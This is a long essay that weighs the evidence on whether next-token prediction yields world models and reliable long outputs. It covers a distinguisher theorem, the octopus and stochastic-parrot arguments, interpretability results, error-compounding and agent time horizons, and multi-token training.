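The main theorem does not require a small gap. It applies to a chosen window of k tokens, a tolerance ε, and limits on the size and running time of the distinguishers. Training networks of two slightly different sizes, each to the lowest next-token loss it can reach, yields a suitable model with a probability of at least 0.9. No distinguisher within those limits can tell this model's text from the training text with an advantage above ε. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and does not depend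 on the length of the documents.

In the proof, any successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of a, someone could build a somewhat larger network that contains both the model and the distinguisher, and that lowers the probability of whatever the distinguisher flags. Cao and Vempala show that this would reduce the loss by at least a²/4k. So if moving to the next size reduces the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher with an advantage above ε can exist, and this can be known without searching for one. The total possible reduction in loss is limited, so large reductions can happen at only a limited number of sizes, and a starting size chosen at random from a long enough list is probably not one of them.

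This result substantially supports the argument from prediction. If a small network can check the steps of a calculation, and the calculations in the training text pass, then a model with the lowest loss must write calculations that nearly always pass too, for up to k tokens, even though training never scored it on a whole calculation. But the guarantee covers only errors that a small distinguisher can detect. Such a distinguisher can catch bad grammar, or a detective novel that names a culprit who isn't one of its characters, but it would have to solve the crime itself to catch a plausible but wrong suspect.

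The guarantee also covers only how well the model matches its training text, which can be wrong. If half the documents on a subject repeat a myth, the ideal model will repeat it in half the documents it writes. The match holds on average over openings taken from the training documents, so the guarantee doesn't cover a prompt unlike any of them.

Several gaps separate the theorem from the models people use. Cao and Vempala assume that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size, and ordinary training may not. Their proof is for recurrent networks, which carry a working memory forward from token to token, while nearly all large language models are transformers, which can access all the earlier tokens in their input. It is not known how much training text the procedure would need. The bound on running time is also very large, because it multiplies the distinguisher's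 time by (k2^k)^O(k/ε²), which is exponential in the square of the window's length. They think this kind of running time is unavoidable for some texts, such as prime factorisations, which are easy to check but hard to produce.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that predicting text does not lead to understanding, because a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, even in principle. By form they mean marks on a page, bytes or movements of the speech organs. They define meaning as the relationship between linguistic form and something outside language, a working definition that Bender (2024) repeats in lecture slides.

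Their thought experiment has two castaways, on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns how one castaway tends to answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that castaway's place. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly with general praise. Then a bear attacks, and the castaway, who has only a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful answer.

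The octopus story combines a point about definitions with a prediction about behaviour. If meaning is a relationship between text and things outside it, then text alone does not contain meaning, however well a system predicts, and no experiment can overturn that. The prediction about behaviour has held up less well, because current assistants give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. The octopus overheard only two people's conversations, while a language model's training text includes many descriptions of bears, sticks and improvised weapons, written by people who have dealt with them. A defender of Bender and Koller could answer that the model is reusing other people's understanding, but that would not matter to someone facing a bear if the answer worked.

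Their claim also applies less widely than it did in 2020. Many models now learn from images as well as text, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards connects the text of a program with what happens when the program runs. Both give the model something besides linguistic form to learn from. Whether that is enough is a separate dispute. Yann LeCun argues that machines need to learn from sensory data such as video.

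The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the same line of criticism. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and two co-authors, 2021) says that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and warns that leaderboard scores mislead when nobody examines how a system achieves them. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on the probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". In the later *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender writes that the phrase was an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text, and objects to reports that she called AI in general a stochastic parrot.

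Scott Alexander replies in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that such descriptions confuse levels of explanation. He extends his comparison with evolution by matching the levels in people and machines, with AI companies in the place of evolution. At the next level down, he matches next-token training with predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. Below that are the structures that this learning builds, such as a person's knowledge that tigers pounce, and at the bottom are the details of neurons or network weights. He concludes that a person is only a predictor on any level where an AI is.

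The parallel between brains and language models is looser than that. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory of predictive coding, and two systems that both learn by prediction can learn very different things if one predicts sights, sounds and pain and the other predicts text. Alexander leaves the difference between tokens and sense data for a later essay. He says that the inside of a language model "probably" looks like a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are and how they change that a system can use to predict and plan. Researchers have begun to test this claim.

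### Evidence from inside networks

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a world small enough to check completely, the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs that they trap between their own, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already there. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal about once in ten thousand moves. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games.

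They then used a probe to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small program that learns to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. It misread the state of a square 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained copy of the network. Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so they also changed the internal activity to flip the colour of a disc on the represented board. The predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it. This last test is the most important because it shows that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose its predictions. "Haphazardly stitching together" is a poor description of this, although by Bender and Koller's definition the network still hasn't learned what an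 Othello disc is.

Commercial language models are far harder to examine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of the network that was easier to interpret, made up of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then checked their interpretation by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

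In one experiment the model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". So a model that produces one token at a time can select a word several tokens ahead and lead up to it, although the plan here concerned rhyme, which is a matter of linguistic form.

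In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts in sequence, with Texas as an intermediate step that it never wrote down.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by an Anthropic team, examines how the same model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and judge whether the next word fits. It sees tokens, which do not show their length, so it must have learned how many characters each contains. The team found that the model represents the character count as a six-dimensional helix, which Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay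 roughly explains as a compromise. A separate dimension for each of a hundred positions would use too much of the network's capacity, and a single dimension would be too coarse for comparing the count with the line's width. The network learned this internal model of a page because it helps predict line breaks.

Anthropic's results also complicate Alexander's account. He writes that people and AIs both do arithmetic by familiar steps such as carrying the one, with stranger processes underlying those steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one. It had learned a method of adding that worked and, separately, the way people explain addition.

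These findings come from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations describe an approximation of the network. The findings establish that some planning and some multi-step reasoning happen inside a commercial model, but it is unknown how much of the model's behaviour works this way.

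### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can also predict accurately when its model of the world is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. By the usual tests, the networks seemed to have learned the map. Given a starting point and a destination, they produced legal turns almost every time, and a probe like the one used on Othello-GPT could usually read off the current intersection.

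Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. If two different routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes end at different intersections, it should tell them apart. None of the networks did well on these tests overall. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted one network's output, it included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets. The errors also made navigation less reliable when the researchers forced detours. With about a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, the share of journeys that a network completed correctly could fall from nearly all to about two-thirds.

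The training data made a large difference. Networks trained on random wandering through the streets recovered more of the map than those trained only on efficient routes. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Good players and sensible drivers cover only a small part of the possible positions and routes, so a network that learns from them can predict very well without getting the rest right. Most human writing is also purposeful and selective, so the Othello-GPT result may not extend to language models.

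In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, then briefly trained it to predict the force acting on a planet. If the network had been using Newton's law of gravity to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples. Its force predictions were badly wrong, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. Several general-purpose language models given examples of forces in their prompts also failed to recover Newton's law, although their training data certainly included it.

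Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested Othello networks in the same way. When trained further on a new task, the networks tended to treat two boards as alike if the same next moves were legal on both, even when the discs were arranged differently. This is compatible with the older finding that a probe can read the whole board from a network, since a network may contain information that it does not readily use when learning something new.

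The best reading of the mixed evidence is that next-token training builds models of the world to the extent that differences in the world change the next token in the training data. Predicting moves in random Othello games eventually requires the position of nearly every disc, and a network trained on those games learns the board. Efficient taxi routes rarely depend on the side streets, so a network's map of those streets can be wrong. A planet's next position can be predicted from its recent ones, so the network doesn't need to learn the gravitational force. In a detective novel, usually only a few tokens depend on the culprit's name, though other text may well give a network practice at weighing motives and alibis.

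Near-perfect prediction of all possible text would require a model of almost everything in the world, but that supports only limited conclusions about real models. Real models have a loss above the minimum, measured on a selection of text, and their remaining errors may fall on the new tasks people want to use them for. This weakens the sufficiency claim, which requires understanding that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, not just good average prediction. The foundation claim is stronger. It requires the predictor to start with many useful internal models, which the work on Othello-GPT and Claude makes credible, and it allows for developers to correct the faulty ones with tools, varied data and training on the results of actions.

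## Whether errors multiply as the output gets longer

A model can know a lot about the world and still get a long answer wrong, because it writes one token at a time and normally cannot go back and change one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, based the best-known mathematical argument against language models on this point. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in his slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University, he called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If he is right, this problem undermines the foundation claim as much as the sufficiency claim, because a core that goes wrong in any long piece of work would be little use to an AGI.

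### The argument and its assumptions

Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. A different choice of synonym doesn't count as an error here, but a wrong digit does. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1 percent, the chance that an answer is correct falls to one half at 69 tokens (the half-life), 37 percent at 100 tokens, and 0.7 percent at 500 tokens. Chains of thought are often much longer. The median length of the reasoning in K2-Horizon's writing tasks is 3,600 tokens, and a model would need an e of about 1 in 5,200 to have an even chance of writing that many without an error.

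The same formula has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the longest task, in steps, that a model completes with success rate s when its accuracy on each step is p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50 percent, H is 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of 99 percent, 693 steps at 99.9 percent and 6,931 steps at 99.99 percent. Each tenfold increase in length comes from an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely change scores on a test of short questions. So even if all its assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. LeCun's argument also requires e to stay too high for useful work, which the formula cannot establish.

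*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the argument: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

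### A few decisive tokens

The error rate is clearly not constant, since a model is far more likely to get a date wrong than the word "the" before a noun. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge. Grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the other tokens, so Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates. They cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depended markedly on distant context. Models' loss on those tokens closely tracked their task performance, while loss on the other 91 percent had almost no relation to it.

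Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't by itself make a correct answer more likely. If 10 tokens in 100 are key and each goes wrong 10 percent of the time, the average error rate is still 1 percent, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The chance of getting a long answer right improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The table assumes that each key token goes wrong 1 percent of the time and that the others never do.

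| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 9 percent of them | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| The square root of the length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| 9 percent, but never more than 50 | 91% | 61% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that the number of critical decisions, k, grows slowly or stops growing as the output gets longer, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of them. But the 9 percent they cite is a share of the text, and if that share stays constant, the chance of an error-free output still decays exponentially, only with a longer half-life. They acknowledge that they combined other researchers' findings and did not fit the curves to data, and that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. A hard cap on k also seems unlikely for open-ended work,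 where new decisions keep coming up.

There is better evidence that single tokens can be decisive. *Blink of an eye* (2025) cites a report by Phi-4's developers that the probability of a correct answer to a mathematics problem can fall sharply after a single token. In the paper's own experiments, short "critical windows" of this kind often coincided with failures on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

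Errors are also not independent, because a model that has made one tends to write text that fits it. Suppose that errors average one per 100 tokens but come in bursts of five. A burst then starts at only one token in 500, and about 82 percent of 100-token answers contain no errors, compared with 37 percent when errors are independent. The answers that do contain errors are worse than they would be if errors were independent, because they contain several errors that are consistent with each other.

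Mistakes also vary from one attempt to the next. In a study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, without further training. This method helps much less when the model lacks a fact, because all the attempts then tend to fail in the same way.

### Recovering from mistakes

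LeCun's formula depends most heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. Miranda describes an alternative, a chain with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that a model on track has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, and a model off track has a 20 percent chance of recovering. In the long run, departures from the track must balance returns to it. If π is the probability of being on track, then

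π × 0.01 = (1 − π) × 0.20

and π = 0.20 / 0.21, or about 95 percent. A model that starts on track stays at or above this level however long it writes. With a recovery rate of 1 percent, the figure would be 50 percent, and with no recovery it would fall towards zero.

These rates are only illustrative. Miranda proposes testing whether a permanent-error or a recoverable-error model better fits the success rates of systems that work with an automatic proof checker, but reports no results. LeCun's formula gives the probability that a model never makes an error, while the two-state chain gives the probability that its work is in good order at a particular step. The second probability is usually the one that matters for a chain of thought, because a model can write a wrong intermediate result, notice it and still give the right answer. But if an agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, good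 work afterwards may not undo the damage.

LeCun does not think chain of thought solves the problem. In the interview *AI for the Real World*, he calls it a "very, very inefficient" way of getting autoregressive systems to approach reasoning. He thinks reasoning should be a search through an internal model of the world. His objection is to the efficiency and quality of the reasoning, and it doesn't show that a model cannot correct its errors.

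Developers can also let a model revise its tokens. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model at Meta to return to recent tokens and sample them again, using the tokens that followed. This is often easier than the original prediction, since the next word helps show what the previous one should have been. Scores on reasoning and coding benchmarks rose by a relative 5 to 10 percent, roughly. Because the method covers only a short window, it can fix a slip in the last few words but not a false premise several paragraphs back.

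### Models that read their own mistakes

Another version of LeCun's argument doesn't assume a constant error rate. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a supporter argues that GPT-4 predicts text well only when the preceding text resembles human writing. Each token the model adds moves the text slightly further from the human writing it was trained on, so its predictions should get worse as the output gets longer. This is exposure bias extended over a long output. It also casts doubt on the two-state chain, because a model that is already off track may have difficulty recovering.

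Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50 percent until about turn 69.

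Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was completely correct, smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start because the text was longer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this loss. But the more errors the history contained, the more errors all of these models made, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

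Self-conditioning makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake, so a realistic two-state chain for these models would have a lower recovery rate than their skill on an error-free history suggests. It cannot cause the first mistake, because the history contains no errors until then.

Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to produce the likeliest continuation. The second is that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. There is some evidence for the second reason, since models without this training self-conditioned less when the researchers removed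 earlier turns from their input. Telling models without this training to check their answers did not fully stop the self-conditioning.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Among the frontier models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. Addition is an easy task with a single right answer, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Even so, the gap between the two DeepSeek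 models is hard to reconcile with the claim that longer output must make autoregressive models less reliable, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more and still added up far longer lists correctly.

### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple were more pessimistic, claiming that reasoning models only appear to think because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so the failure is in carrying out the plan rather than in choosing it.

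Such a failure can look sudden in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. A solver that gets 99.9 percent of moves right and never corrects itself would finish eight discs, or 255 moves, 77 percent of the time, and twelve discs, or 4,095 moves, 2 percent of the time. A graph of its success rate by number of discs would show a collapse, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

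Other critics objected that some of the Apple puzzles required longer answers than the models were allowed to write, and that some had no solution. Failing such a puzzle provides no evidence about thinking, since nobody could have passed. Neither objection applies to the running totals of Sinha and colleagues, where every problem had an answer and models without a chain of thought failed after a few short turns. Some of the weakness in long execution is therefore real.

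### A half-life for agents

Agents can use tools and check their work, so their success on long tasks is a better test of whether errors multiply in practice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, gives agents tasks that take people different amounts of time. It then fits a curve that predicts each agent's success from the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

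Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that these results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. One explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. The 80 percent horizon should then be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 32 percent, of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 percent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

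Claude Opus 4.5 departed much further from a constant failure rate. METR first estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, about 9 percent as long. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon would have been 93 minutes, and the model would have completed 27-minute tasks about 94 percent of the time rather than 80 percent. By the same reasoning, its success on tasks beyond five hours should fall more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict.

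In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

A κ of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a κ below 1 means it falls with task length. Most estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. At that value, the 80 percent horizon is about 15 percent of the 50 percent horizon, so Opus 4.5 is still somewhat unusual. Ord was puzzled that its fitted κ was close to that of other agents, and suspected noise.

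People had a κ of about 0.37, so their success falls more slowly on very long tasks. In the data that Ord first used, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour ones. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks. Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25 percent because he halved the success rate at each doubling of length, but the model requires squaring it. The human advantage over a constant failure rate is therefore larger than his figure implies. Better error correction could explain this advantage, as could the mix of people with different abilities in the data.

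A similar mixture effect makes the results for agents hard to interpret. Each task could have a constant failure rate, with an agent having a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30 percent chance for a hard one. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent completes on average 60 percent of one-hour tasks and 45 percent of two-hour tasks. The failure rate then seems to fall from 40 percent in the first hour to 25 percent in the second, because most of the hard attempts have already failed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves such as METR's are consistent even with a failure rate that rises within each task.

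The figures for Opus 4.5 are therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Zhao looks for further evidence in repeated attempts at the same task. In the example above, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 45 percent of the time, the same as one attempt at a two-hour task. If failure rates rise within tasks, two successes at the one-hour task should be more likely than one at the two-hour task. If failure rates fall, they should be less likely. METR's data didn't clearly show falling rates. For all five frontier models in the older data release, comparisons of attempts from different batches suggested rising rates.

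That result is tentative. In the newer release, it held for three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test this way. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only tasks with directly measured human times, it held for none of ten. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, although Zhao checked it. The method also assumes that an agent treats the first hour of a long task like a one-hour task. The same pattern could arise if tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. An experiment that stops the same task at several lengths could distinguish between these explanations.

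### Where the exponential still applies

LeCun's formula still describes tasks well when every step is necessary and nothing catches a mistake. It also explains why high reliability is so much harder to reach than a 50 percent success rate. With a constant failure rate, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon, or roughly four minutes for Opus 4.5. With a κ of 0.6, it would be about 15 seconds. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives 99 percent horizons about twenty times longer than the κ curve does, so nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete almost every time. This uncertainty matters a great deal if AGI is defined as requiring dependable work in every occupation.

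The formula gives no reason to expect another architecture to do better unless it makes fewer errors or corrects more of them. A system that plans by predicting successive states of the world can also build on its own mistakes. The experiments on language models by Sinha and colleagues count more against the sufficiency claim than against the foundation claim. Models with more parameters still repeated their own errors, but models with reasoning training did not, even though they also wrote their answers one token at a time.

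## What next-token training fails to learn

The argument about multiplying errors assumes that training has produced a good predictor that occasionally makes mistakes when generating text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* challenges this assumption. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a simple task in which networks trained in the standard way predict one crucial token no better than chance, even on new examples of the same kind they were trained on.

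### The path-finding task

The task uses a graph in which several arms lead away from a start node. Suppose the start is node 7 and the two arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The prompt lists the six connections in random order, then names the start, 7, and the goal, 4. The answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. A person can easily find it by working backwards, since only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 3.

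During training, teacher forcing gives the network the correct earlier nodes. When it predicts the 9, the 3 is already in its input, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts with 3. It can predict the 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut fails at the first step, because both 3 and 5 follow the start node. The right choice depends on where each arm ends. Once the network has learned the shortcut, training on the other tokens no longer helps it learn to make this choice. A network that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has a loss of 0.693 on that token and almost none on the rest. To reduce that loss, it has to learn the entire chain of backward lookups at once, because a chain with one wrong lookup is usually no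 better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first step grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

They tested this on a small transformer, on the larger pre-trained GPT-2, and on Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each network trained on 200,000 graphs and was tested on new graphs of the same shape. The networks reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, or 50 percent for two arms and 20 percent for five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

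Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers trained the networks to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even networks trained from scratch could then solve the task. Writing in this order never requires a guess, because exactly one node leads to each node on the path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no checking procedure added after training can recover a plan that the model never learned. This claim is too strong for small versions of their task, where a harness could detect that a path had missed the goal and try another arm. But a problem with ten successive choices among five options has nearly ten million combinations, too many for random retries to be practical.

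### Predicting several tokens at once

If the earlier answer tokens make the shortcut possible, one remedy is to hide them. Bachmann and Nagarajan do this in what they call teacherless training, where the network sees the graph, followed by placeholders instead of the answer so far, and has to predict the whole path. In most cases this was too hard for the networks to learn at all. It worked on some of the easier graphs, where the networks learned the later nodes first, which suggests that they were working back from the goal.

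Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, use a gentler method. Their network keeps seeing the correct earlier text, but at each position it predicts the next n tokens. It has n output heads, small final sections that share the rest of the network, and the training loss adds up their errors:

Lₙ = −Σₜ [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₙ(xₜ₊ₙ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

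With n = 1, this is ordinary next-token training, apart from the averaging. With n = 2, a network at node 7 in the example has to predict both the 3 and the 9 before seeing the 3. The lookup no longer works for the 9, so the network again learns something about the whole path from this token. When the model writes, it can use just the first head and produce one token at a time as usual.

On real data, training models to predict several tokens at once brought moderate gains. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on code, and the largest solved 12 percent more problems on one programming benchmark and 17 percent more on another than a comparable next-token model. Small models did worse than their next-token counterparts. For models with seven billion parameters, predicting four tokens raised the score on one of the benchmarks from 30.0 to 33.8 percent after 200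 billion training tokens, but only from 40.7 to 43.1 percent after a trillion. On multiple-choice language tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four slightly lowered scores.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retested the original task in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* and got a clearer result. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they used, while training to predict one extra token reached 100 percent with half a million examples. They also analysed a very small network mathematically and found that the extra prediction trains one layer to locate the goal, so the next layer can trace the connection back from it.

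The same team then removed the shortcut by using trees that branch at every node. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, although multi-token training was still better in most settings. The gap was largest on a logic task where the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. The model solved 10 percent of these problems with next-token training, 28 percent when trained to predict two tokens, and 87 percent when trained to predict seven. On a number puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 percent. These models had to answer directly, without first trying out possibilities in writing.

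In the tests in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), training models to predict later tokens as well consistently made them worse at predicting the next one. Developers have still adopted the method, and Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 among the leading models that use it. The method changes the training task, but the models still generate text autoregressively, one token at a time.

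### Originality and planning ahead

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to tasks with many right answers. One of its examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents the joke has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because "sneakers" is what connects shoes with spies.

Their simplest task reduces this to triplets of two children followed by their shared parent. The easy way to produce a new triplet is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But in training the network is given both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share and never learns to choose the parent first. It then has to learn each pair of siblings separately. With 100 parents of 50 children each, that means learning about 250,000 ordered pairs of children instead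 of 5,000 parent-child links.

The researchers scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Combining teacherless training with ordinary next-token training raised a two-billion-parameter model's score nearly fivefold on the tasks that involved finding connections. The models trained only on next-token prediction lost points mainly by repeating their training examples.

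This failure is weaker than the one in the path-finding task. Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. They leave open how chain of thought or reinforcement learning would change the result. In a first test on summarising news, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every dataset.

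Bachmann and Nagarajan had already speculated that next-token training on novels would produce dull stories. A writer may need to plan the backstory that will resolve a conflict before planning the conflict itself, but a model that sees both during training can predict the resolution without learning to plan them. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test this idea. There is some evidence that models do plan ahead after ordinary training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, selected a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* describes how researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from activity in the middle layers of a six-billion-parameter model. Planning a rhyme takes far less foresight than planning a novel, but these findings are evidence against the claim that next-token training never produces planning.

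### How fragile the failure is

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the broader conclusion. The paper confirms that small transformers cannot learn the original task, even on nine-node graphs with new examples throughout training. But several small changes make the task learnable without replacing next-token prediction. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens at random. If the 3 is missing, the network has to find the 9 another way, and working back from the 4 gives it practice at part of what the first step requires.

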